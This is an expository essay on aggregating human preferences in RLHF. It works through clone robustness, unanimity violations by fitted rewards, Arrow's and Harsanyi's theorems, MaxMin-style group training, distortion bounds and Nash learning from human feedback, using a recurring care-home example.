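Suppose the sampled answers contain one P, one D and fifty phrasings of N. The phrasings tie with each other, and each loses narrowly to P. Comparisons with D, where N did best, now make up only about a fiftieth of each phrasing's total. P scores 0.5100 and each phrasing of N scores 0.5096, so P wins, although N would have won with a single phrasing.

Voting theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding a copy of a candidate can't change the outcome. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the idea to answers that are similar but not identical. Distance here means distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. Their definition has the form of a continuity condition. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if for every tolerance δ > 0 there is a distance ε > 0 such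 that, when someone adds an answer within ε of an existing one,

- the new answer and its neighbour get rewards within δ of each other, and
- no existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

They require this only when the data match the population's true win rates, because extra comparisons in a small dataset may carry new information. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails the requirement even with this restriction.

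To limit the effect of near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues weight answers by how distinctive they are. An answer's weight w is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A comparison between answers y and z counts in the loss in proportion to w(y) · w(z). For example, let the space be a square with answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the copy and the original together weigh 0.42, and the other two weigh 0.34 and 0.24. The copy increases the group's influence slightly instead of doubling it. The weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones, provided that raters' values change gradually from one answer to a similar one.

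They also tried it on model-written descriptions of Paris. A language model simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward, but art overtook it once the team added near-copies to the data. Under the weighted fit, the rewards hardly changed. The team built this dataset to demonstrate the problem, so it can't show how common the problem is in practice.

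The weights depend on the choice of embedding and of the space of possible answers, and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. In the care-home example, N now beats P if D's region takes up more than 2% of that space. The number of paraphrases no longer affects the result, but someone still has to decide whether "it is wrong" and "it is wrong unless the parent is in danger" are one answer or two, and how much of the space each should get.

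### How a reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Borda at least respects unanimity. If every rater prefers y to z, then y beats any third answer at least as often as z does, so y gets the higher reward. But this assumes the reward model can set each answer's score independently. A real reward model is a single network, so changing its weights to improve one answer's score changes other scores too.

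The simplest restricted case is a linear reward. Each answer has a fixed list of features x, and its reward is the weighted sum θ · x. Training a new final layer on a frozen language model gives a linear reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with most other convex losses, can produce a reward that ranks an answer below one that every rater likes less.

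An example from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, shows how this can happen with a single rater. With some numbers filled in, it has three answers on a plane: a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). The rater's own weights are (0.5, 1), so a is worth 0.5, c is worth 0.05 and b is worth 0. Now fit θ to the rater's three choices, with its length fixed at 1. The rater's own direction is available, but it isn't the best fit:

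| Comparison | Loss with θ in the rater's own direction | Loss with the best-fitting θ, (0.998, 0.055) |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Answer a lies far from b and c, which are close together. Turning θ towards a widens the two large gaps between a and the other answers, which greatly reduces the loss. It also puts b and c in the wrong order, with c's reward at −0.09 and b's at 0, but this adds little loss because the gap between them is small.

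If θ could be any length, the failure would disappear, because scaling up the rater's own weights would drive all three losses towards zero. With several raters, disagreement restricts the reward gaps as the limit on θ's length does here. When some raters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, the loss penalises a large gap in either direction, so the gaps stay modest and fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse.

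Ge and colleagues' own example works this way. Put a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Say two-thirds of the raters have weights (1, 1) and rank a first and c last, while one-third have weights (−1, 0) and rank them the other way round. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires θ to point along (1, 0). Then add a near-copy of each answer, with c's copy at about (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to c. But the fitted θ still points almost exactly to the right, and the copy lies slightly to the left, so its reward is lower. (A later paper notes that the published proof of the theorem contains a wrong value of θ, but that correcting it leaves the theorem standing.)

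Complete agreement among many raters is rare. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when a few written principles replace the raters, and each principle counts as a vote for the answer that satisfies it better. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward.

Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule using only majority labels must also sometimes violate unanimity. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some linear reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland score. This rule respects unanimity and satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, which means it reproduces the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form one that a linear reward can express. But it assumes that a reward linear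 in the features can express each rater's own ranking.

### Bigger reward models or better data?

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible doesn't guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. In both cases, it can fail with only two features and three raters.

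For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It places all but one so that a linear reward, and no other polynomial of that degree, achieves the lowest possible loss. It places the last answer very close to one of the others, shifted in a direction that all the raters prefer but that lowers this reward. Adding this answer barely changes the fitted reward, which therefore ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

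For every fixed model size, there is a dataset on which the model fails, but a larger model could fit that dataset. The theorems therefore don't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the impossibility extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

They prove that the right data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. In each comparison, the difference between the two feature lists is an arrow with a direction and a length. If the arrows have equal length and cover all directions uniformly, and at least two raters differ, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that no one compared. With such data, each rater's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that rater's weights. If θ got a unanimous preference wrong, turning it towards the direction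 everyone prefers would reduce its angle to every rater's weights and lower the total loss, so that θ couldn't have been the best fit.

The directions must be uniform and the lengths equal, though later summaries tend to mention only the directions. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with uniform directions and unequal lengths. Lengths may vary, however, if they do so in the same way for every direction and every rater. A developer can equalise lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is harder and may mean reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. How many comparisons would be enough is an open question.

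Even ideal data don't restore pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a loss. If two groups want different directions, pairwise majority consistency forces the reward to jump from one group's direction to the other's when the second group's share passes 50%. A developer might prefer a direction in between.

### How much slack the axioms need

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and the comparisons as given and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They give each answer a private correction, called slack:

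reward of answer c = θ · x_c + ε_c

Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse. With θ = 1, adding a slack of 1.001 to the middle answer's reward puts it on top, since the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2.

Their program minimizes the total slack needed to satisfy every unanimous preference and every majority preference by at least a small margin. When majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle, but it never drops a unanimous preference. A solution exists for any set of rankings the raters give.

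Slack belongs to particular answers in the dataset, so it is no use for scoring new ones. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference that it gets wrong, or right by too little, without help from slack. The team tested both versions on rankings from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four model-written statements on a topic. They used 500 questions and 768 features, and counted violations with the slack removed:

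| Method | All preferences violated | Unanimous | Majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report this as a 16.12% reduction in violations, but the drop from 17.51% to 1.39% is 16.12 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 92%. The first version also needed little slack, about 0.002 in total. With θ at zero, meeting every constraint through slack alone would have taken a total of no more than 0.02, so the features accounted for most of the constraint satisfaction.

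The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, the team counted violations on the same preferences it had used for fitting, and a model with 768 adjustable weights could memorise much of the order of 2,000 statements. The table doesn't measure how well the reward ranks unseen answers, which is what matters for training. Second, the new method directly optimises for the preferences being counted, while the Bradley–Terry fit takes account of the size of each majority.

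By this count, ranking N above P in the care-home example is a violation, because 51 of the 100 raters prefer P. Someone who thinks Borda is right to choose N would not call that ranking an error. The drop in unanimous violations, from 2.24% to 0.44%, is an improvement by either standard.

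## What do the theorems of Arrow and Harsanyi permit?

More data or a larger network can correct some of a reward model's errors, but it can't help when the raters' combined preferences run in a circle. Suppose the care-home raters fall into three equal camps (P calls the move permissible, N lays out both sides, D calls it wrong):

- One third rank P first, N second and D last.
- One third rank N first, D second and P last.
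- One third rank D first, P second and N last. (They think the move is wrong, but they dislike fence-sitting even more than a verdict they reject.)

Two-thirds prefer P to N, two-thirds prefer N to D, and two-thirds prefer D to P. This is a Condorcet cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so a perfect fit would need

r(P) − r(N) = log 2,  r(N) − r(D) = log 2,  r(D) − r(P) = log 2

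The right-hand sides add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. The left-hand sides add up to 0 whatever the rewards are, because each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So no scalar reward can fit all three win rates. All three answers have a Borda score of ½, so the best fit gives them the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair. Training on that reward does not change the policy.

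### Richer representations expose more cycles

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) begins its argument with a cycle that has these win rates. A reward model computes the reward from an embedding, or representation, of the prompt and answer, so two answers with the same representation must get the same reward.

A model that represented only whether an answer takes a side could not distinguish P from D. P beats N two-thirds of the time and D beats N one-third of the time, so answers that take a side beat N half the time on average. The data would contain no cycle under this crude representation, but the cycle would return under a finer one that separates P from D.

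Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows every true win rate, splits exactly into two terms:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward gap))

Here p is the true win rate for a pair of answers, and p̃ is the average win rate over all pairs the representation doesn't distinguish from it. The term comparing p with p̃ is the *embedding loss*, which comes from ignoring real distinctions. The term comparing p̃ with the reward's prediction is the *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing what remains onto one scale. In the care-home cycle, the lowest achievable total loss is 0.057 per comparison with either representation, but it is all embedding loss with the crude one and all agreement cost with the fine one.

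A richer representation never increases the embedding loss. The team proves only that it raises a lower bound on the agreement cost, which doesn't guarantee that the cost itself rises. In experiments on simulated raters, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot conversations, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which the team takes as a sign that a representation can be too rich.

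If a finer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, any reward available with the coarser one is still available, so the lowest achievable total can't go up. Where the measured total did go up, the cause must be imperfect fitting or estimation. Still, as reward models improve, a growing part of their remaining error may come from disagreement between people, which no network can remove.

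### Arrow's theorem

Majority rule produces the cycle, so perhaps a different rule would avoid the trouble. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can, if it must also meet some conditions that look mild. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF. With at least three answers to rank, the conditions are:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
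- *Transitivity.* Its output is a consistent ranking. Any scalar reward satisfies this automatically.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of two answers depends only on how each rater ranks those two.
- *No dictator.* There is no rater whose strict preferences always prevail.

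Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five. The three camps provide a short proof for rules that treat all raters alike and all answers alike. By independence, such a rule must treat every two-to-one split the same way, which leaves three possibilities:

- It sides with the larger group. Then the profile above puts P over N, N over D and D over P, which isn't a ranking.
- It sides with the smaller group. Then the same circle runs in reverse.
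- It declares a tie. Now let two camps rank P, N, D and the other D, P, N. P ties with D, and D ties with N, so P must tie with N. But everyone prefers P to N, so the rule violates unanimity.

Arrow's full proof also covers rules that treat raters or answers unequally, and shows that the only ones left are dictatorships.

Borda treats raters equally, respects unanimity and always produces a ranking, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that no single voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every rater equally. Borda does give up independence. In the original profile of 51 and 49 raters, it selects N. If the 49 moved D from second place to last, P would win by 0.755 to 0.745, even though nobody would have changed their mind about P against N. Mishra also recommends that developers publish their voting rule, which is good advice whether or not that conclusion is right, since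 each rule gives up something different.

### What rankings leave out

Whether giving up independence is a real loss depends on whether D's position shows how much raters care about the choice between P and N. If it does, a rule that satisfies independence cannot use that information.

The economist Amartya Sen traced Arrow's result to the fact that rankings omit how much each person cares. A natural response is to replace each ranking with numbers that measure how good each answer is for that person. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this point in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* when introducing their own rules for combining rewards.

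But numbers alone aren't enough. Sen proved that the impossibility survives if every person has a private scale. If we could multiply all of Ann's numbers by ten without changing their meaning, then adding them to Ben's would tell us nothing. To escape, we need comparisons between people, for example that Ben loses more from P than Ann gains. Comparing gains and losses is enough to make a sum meaningful, and comparing levels (who is worse off?) is enough for a minimum. (Whether choices between answers reveal any of this is the subject of the next section.)

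### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi, also an economist, showed that with richer preferences a scalar isn't just possible but required. His theorem concerns preferences over *lotteries*, which are probability mixes of outcomes. A policy that answers N 70% of the time and P 30% of the time is a lottery in this sense. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the premises for artificial agents. The expected-utility axioms are:

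- *Consistency.* The person can rank all lotteries without contradiction.
- *Independence* (a different condition from Arrow's). Someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q still prefers p after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.
- *Continuity.* If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mix of p and r is better than q, and some other mix of them is worse.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the average of a utility function V, and only the zero and the unit of V are arbitrary. Now suppose that each individual satisfies the axioms, that society's ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then

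V(society) = c + w₁ · V₁ + w₂ · V₂ + … + wₙ · Vₙ

for some constant c and weights w, which are the same for every lottery.

To see why, suppose there are three answers. A is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, B is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and C is worth ½ to each. A coin flip between A and B has an expected utility of ½ for each, so both are indifferent between the flip and C, and society must be too. Society's preferences also satisfy the axioms, so the flip's social value is the average of A's and B's. C's social value must therefore equal that average, with no bonus for treating Ann and Ben equally. The same reasoning applies to any mix of any lotteries, and the only formula that fits every case is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant.

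Harsanyi's theorem is the best argument for a scalar reward, because it derives the scalar from premises about rational choice instead of assuming it. Once every answer has a social value, cycles can't arise. The result also matches RLHF, which evaluates a policy by averaging the reward over its answers. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Harsanyi's individuals supply utilities and he considers one fixed set of preferences, while Arrow requires a rule that works for every possible set.

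The conclusion also holds approximately when violations of unanimity are small. Suppose society sometimes ranks a lottery below one that nobody prefers to it, but never by more than ε. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that society's utility then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum. If social value runs from 0 to 100 and no violation exceeds 4 points, some weighted sum matches society's utility to within 2 points. Reward models can reverse unanimous preferences, but if the reversals are small, the reward is still close to a weighted sum.

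### Objections to Harsanyi's premises

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the 51 raters value P at 1, N at 0.9 and D at 0, while the 49 value N at 1, D at 0.5 and P at 0. With equal weights, N beats P by 94.9 to 51. If each of the 51 has ten times the weight of each of the 49, P beats N by 510 to 508. Both results are consistent with the theorem. Some weights could also be negative. Pitis deliberately assumes only that society is indifferent between two options when everyone is, so that society can go against a sociopath's preferences when nobody else cares either way. Positive weights need a stronger axiom, that society also follows unanimous preferences.

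Equal weights aren't a neutral choice either, because each person's utility has an arbitrary unit. Giving everyone's best answer a 1 and worst answer a 0, as in this example, amounts to assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose two siblings both want their parent to try a week in a care home. One hopes the parent will move in and expects the trial to lead to that. The other hopes the parent will stay at home and expects the trial to rule out a move. They agree on the trial only because they disagree about its effects, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is a good idea. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's goals with one set of probabilities, such as the AI agent's own. The theorem then applies, but the reward represents what people would want if they shared the agent's beliefs, which may differ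 from the preferences they reported.

For agents that act over time, people must discount the future equally as well. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that combines two goals. Play is worth 0.5 a day, but its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 a day and loses only 10% of its value per day. Adding up both goals gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
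| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it repeats the calculation and chooses one more day of play, and so on, until it has carried out the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that when discount rates can differ, no reward based only on the current situation and action can both combine the goals in Harsanyi's way and keep the agent to its plans, so the reward must also depend on what happened earlier.

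The economist Peter Diamond questioned in 1967 whether society should obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose two patients need the same kidney equally badly, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that "Ann wins a fair draw" and "Ann gets it through favouritism" are different outcomes and can have different values. But this reply only works if the individuals themselves value fairness, because if neither patient cares how the choice is made, society must be indifferent too.

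The objection applies directly to policies. A mix of answers can never have a higher average reward than the highest-reward answer in it, so no scalar reward for single answers will favour giving P on some occasions and N on others, even if fairness to people on both sides calls for it. In RLHF, only the penalty for drifting from the starting policy preserves such a mix.

Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure how well off people are, because they come from choices between gambles and so also reflect attitudes to risk. If Ann's well-being is b and she is cautious, she might choose between gambles by the average of √b. Harsanyi's formula then adds up √b, but a utilitarian who cares about well-being would add up b. Ann's risk-free outcomes rank in the same order by either number, so her choices among them can't settle which is right.

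### Sum, product and minimum

Someone who rejects Harsanyi's premises can use a different welfare function. Suppose three people's utilities for three answers are known and comparable. P and N are as before, and R is a polite refusal to discuss the question.

| Answer | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| N | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | **147** | 3 |
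| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | **4** |

The sum selects P, because Ann and Ben together gain 6 over N while Cleo loses 2. The product depends on proportional changes, and it ranks N above P because Cleo's utility falling to a third outweighs the other two rising by 43% each. The minimum selects the refusal. The usual complaint against the minimum is that it would still select the refusal if P were worth a million to Ann and Ben.

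The product requires a meaningful zero but not a common unit. If all of Cleo's utilities were multiplied by ten, every product would also be multiplied by ten and N would still win. Adding 10 to each of her utilities would instead make P the winner, by 1,100 to 637.

Park and colleagues use a formula that covers a whole range of attitudes to inequality with one parameter, α:

combined reward = (1/α) · log(average of e^(α · rᵢ) over all people i)

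As α approaches 0, the result approaches the plain average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. In the table, P has the highest average. At α = −1, N scores highest with 4.06, against 4.00 for R and 2.10 for P. At α = −2, R scores highest. A developer who uses this formula still has to choose α, which sets how much extra weight the worst-off get.

### Training for the worst-off group

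Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built the minimum into training. They begin with a theorem about a single reward fitted to several groups. For each group, they measure the gap between the policy trained on the shared reward and the best policy for that group alone. The gap is at least a constant times

ε · (1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the data, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. A small group with unusual preferences therefore faces the largest guaranteed gap. The team describes this as an impossibility result for training on a single reward. But when two groups want different things, no single policy can be the best one for both, and this includes policies trained by the team's own method.

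The method has two stages:

- *Sorting raters into groups.* The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Every rater joins the group whose reward model best explains their choices. Each reward model then trains again on its own members' choices, and the two steps repeat until the groups settle.
- *Training the policy.* In each round, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

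In a small test with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated raters liked positive reviews and 20% liked short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of raters. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A policy trained on that reward beat the original model 45% of the time by the smaller group's standards and 55% by the larger group's. With MaxMin-RLHF, those figures rose to 60% and 57.5%. On two other pairs of groups, the smaller group gained about 10 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

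The movie reviews are an easy test case because a review can easily be both positive and short. An answer to the care-home question must either give a verdict or withhold one, so pleasing one camp is more likely to displease another.

MaxMin-RLHF also has to identify the worst-off group, which requires comparing reward levels between groups, and raters' choices don't support that comparison. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so adding 5 to every reward in one group's model changes none of its predictions but could stop that group from counting as the worst off. The developer therefore needs a convention, such as setting each group's average reward under the starting policy to zero, and the choice of convention affects whom the training serves.

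*MPO* (2025) points out that *maximising the minimum* (the MaxMin objective) means maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the total as low as possible. In the table above, all the weight would fall on Cleo. The weights therefore depend on which answers are available, whereas Harsanyi's are fixed in advance.

Later work found that the method performs poorly when the worst-off group supplies little data, because that group's reward model trains only on its own members' choices. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, let all groups train a common set of features, with only a few weights specific to each group. They compared the methods on movie reviews and on school mathematics, where the simulated minority preferred detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score:

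| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On reviews, even the better method fell well short of the 0.808 that a policy achieved when trained on the true preferences. On mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data, presumably because they could then learn preferences that the shared features blur.

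Other methods compromise between the average and the minimum. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep a running average of each group's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and give more weight to groups with lower averages. A group at 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of a group at 0.7. When the groups' averages are almost equal, the method reverts to a plain average. On survey questions, it improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most settings it kept a higher overall average than training on the minimum.

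All these methods give everyone the same policy, which is part of why the groups compete. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. If half the users value only one answer and half value only another, any fixed mix of the two gives people half of what they want on average, while a policy that uses each user's group can give everyone all of it. Their algorithm handles overlapping groups and needs only one comparison per user. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix for the algorithm's worst-served group was worth 1.08 times what that group received. Under a method that ignores groups, the ratio was 1.28.

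For coffee this is clearly an improvement. On the care-home question, it would mean telling each camp what it already wants to hear.

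## How much is lost when raters only compare two answers?

The sum, the product and the minimum all require knowing how much each person values each answer. Raters only report which of two answers they prefer, and people with very different amounts at stake can make the same choices. Here are two sets of utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 100 care-home raters (P calls the move permissible, N lays out both sides, D calls it wrong):

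| Who has more at stake | The 51 value P, N, D at | The 49 value P, N, D at | Total for P | Total for N | Total for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 49 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.2 | 51 | **94.9** | 9.8 |
| The 51 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | **95.1** | 54.1 | 46.55 |

The rankings are the same in both rows, so if raters always choose the answer they value more, every comparison comes out the same and we can't distinguish the two cases however much data we collect. But N is nearly twice as good as P in the top row, and P is nearly twice as good as N in the bottom one. Borda picks N both times and majority rule picks P both times, so each gets one case right.

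### Noise reveals some intensity

Oddly, it helps if raters are inconsistent. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

Pr(y preferred to z) = σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

Here u is the rater's utility and η measures how closely choices follow utilities. (In the bound for MaxMin-RLHF, η stood for a group's share of the data.) At η = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as η grows, raters more reliably choose the answer they value more. At η = 5, a rater who values one answer 0.1 more than the other chooses it 62% of the time, and one who values it 1 more chooses it 99% of the time.

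With η at 5, the two cases no longer produce similar results. P beats N in 32% of comparisons if the 49 have more at stake and in 69% if the 51 do, so Borda and majority rule both pick the better answer in each case.

The signal is weak for strong preferences, though, because the logistic curve flattens. Doubling a gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance that a rater picks the preferred answer only from 92% to 99%. The signal also depends on all raters having the same η, since a careless rater with strong feelings makes the same choices as a careful rater with mild ones.

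### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much utility this can cost. They take the highest average utility as the goal, in line with Harsanyi's theorem, and define a method's *distortion* as a worst case over all possible populations:

distortion = largest possible value of (best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves)

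A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had. The number of comparisons is unlimited, so any loss comes from the kind of data and not the amount. They prove that no method using one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Standard reward learning picks the Borda winner when there is no penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The distortion of this choice is at most the square of this bound, and at least about η when η is large.

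| η | Choice of the better answer at a gap of 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η = 5 and there is a long list of answers, where 2.5% of raters value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. A then has an average utility of 0.025, and every other answer has just under 0.01. But the minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it 51% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the raters 50 to 50, and a method can only guess which answer is best.

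The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large η might be. On the easy comparisons, people gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. Under this model, η must then be at least log 99, or about 4.6. The unavoidable distortion at that value is already 2.3.

### When the comparisons don't match the policy

The drift penalty can make standard reward learning much worse. Suppose η is 10, 99.8% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the remaining 0.2% value only B. If C appears in the data a thousand times as often as A or B, the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B beats C 0.20% of the time and A only 0.11%, so B gets the higher reward.

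If the starting policy almost never writes C, and the penalty keeps training from making it common, the choice is between A and B, and training favours B. B's average utility is 0.002, about a fiftieth of A's. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, no function of η bounds the distortion.

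Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting policy writes. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They prove that when the two match, RLHF with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. When they don't match, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to η times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two sets of probabilities. The exponential loss therefore seems to be more a problem with old or borrowed comparison data than with RLHF itself. Developers can avoid much of it by collecting comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train.

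### Training directly on comparisons

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without a scalar reward. A network takes two answers and predicts the share of raters who prefer one to the other. Since it doesn't give each answer a score of its own, it can represent a Condorcet cycle. (Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model too, but it still assumes one reward per answer, and in Gölz and colleagues' analysis it has the same distortion as RLHF.)

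Training is then a game between two policies. Each answers the same prompt, and its score is the predicted share of raters who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other. The aim is a policy whose average score is at least zero against every rival. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists for any finite list of answers. If both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching. Developers approach this equilibrium by training a model against versions of itself, with a drift penalty for both players.

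For one prompt and no penalty, the equilibrium policy is what voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*. In the care-home profile with firm raters, P beats each of the other answers by 51 to 49. A policy that ever answers N or D therefore loses, on average, to one that always answers P, and the maximal lottery gives P all the weight. Halpern and colleagues note that this happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Sampling D more often, or adding fifty phrasings of N, changes nothing here, whereas either could change the Borda winner. (Near-copies of an answer can still shift a maximal lottery in other cases.)

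When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads its weight over several answers. With the three equal camps of the previous section, whose majorities prefer P to N, N to D and D to P, each answer gets a third of the weight. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, gets only 1/11. A rival that always picks A beats B by 1 vote 7/11 of the time and loses to C by 7 votes 1/11 of the time, so its average margin against the lottery is zero. The same is true of a rival that always picks B or always picks C.

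### Why the worst case can't be improved

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method attains the lowest possible distortion, and the argument is short. Let L = ¼ be the slope of σ at zero, where it is steepest, and let S = (σ(η) − ½) / η be its average slope from 0 to η. For any rater,

Pr(y preferred to z) − ½ ≤ η · (L · u(y) − S · u(z))

If the rater values y more, the left side is at most ηL times the gap, because L is the steepest slope. If the rater values z more, the left side is negative, and its size is at least ηS times the gap. The inequality follows in both cases because S is no larger than L.

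Averaging over raters replaces each utility with an average utility. Now let y come from the equilibrium policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy at least breaks even against every rival, so the left side averages at least zero, and

S · (best average utility) ≤ L · (equilibrium policy's average utility)

The distortion is therefore at most L/S, which equals the lower bound above. The proof also holds under a drift limit, provided the best policy obeys the same limit. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium policy would favour A, which beats B in 73% of direct comparisons.

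The guarantee weakens as raters become more decisive, and for raters who never waver, η is infinite and it gives no protection. If the 49 care-home raters have more at stake, the maximal lottery picks P for a total of 51, while Borda picks N for 94.9. The method still doesn't know anyone's utilities and, like training on majority labels, it lets a lead of two votes decide everything. (Rules that give minorities a proportionate share come later.)

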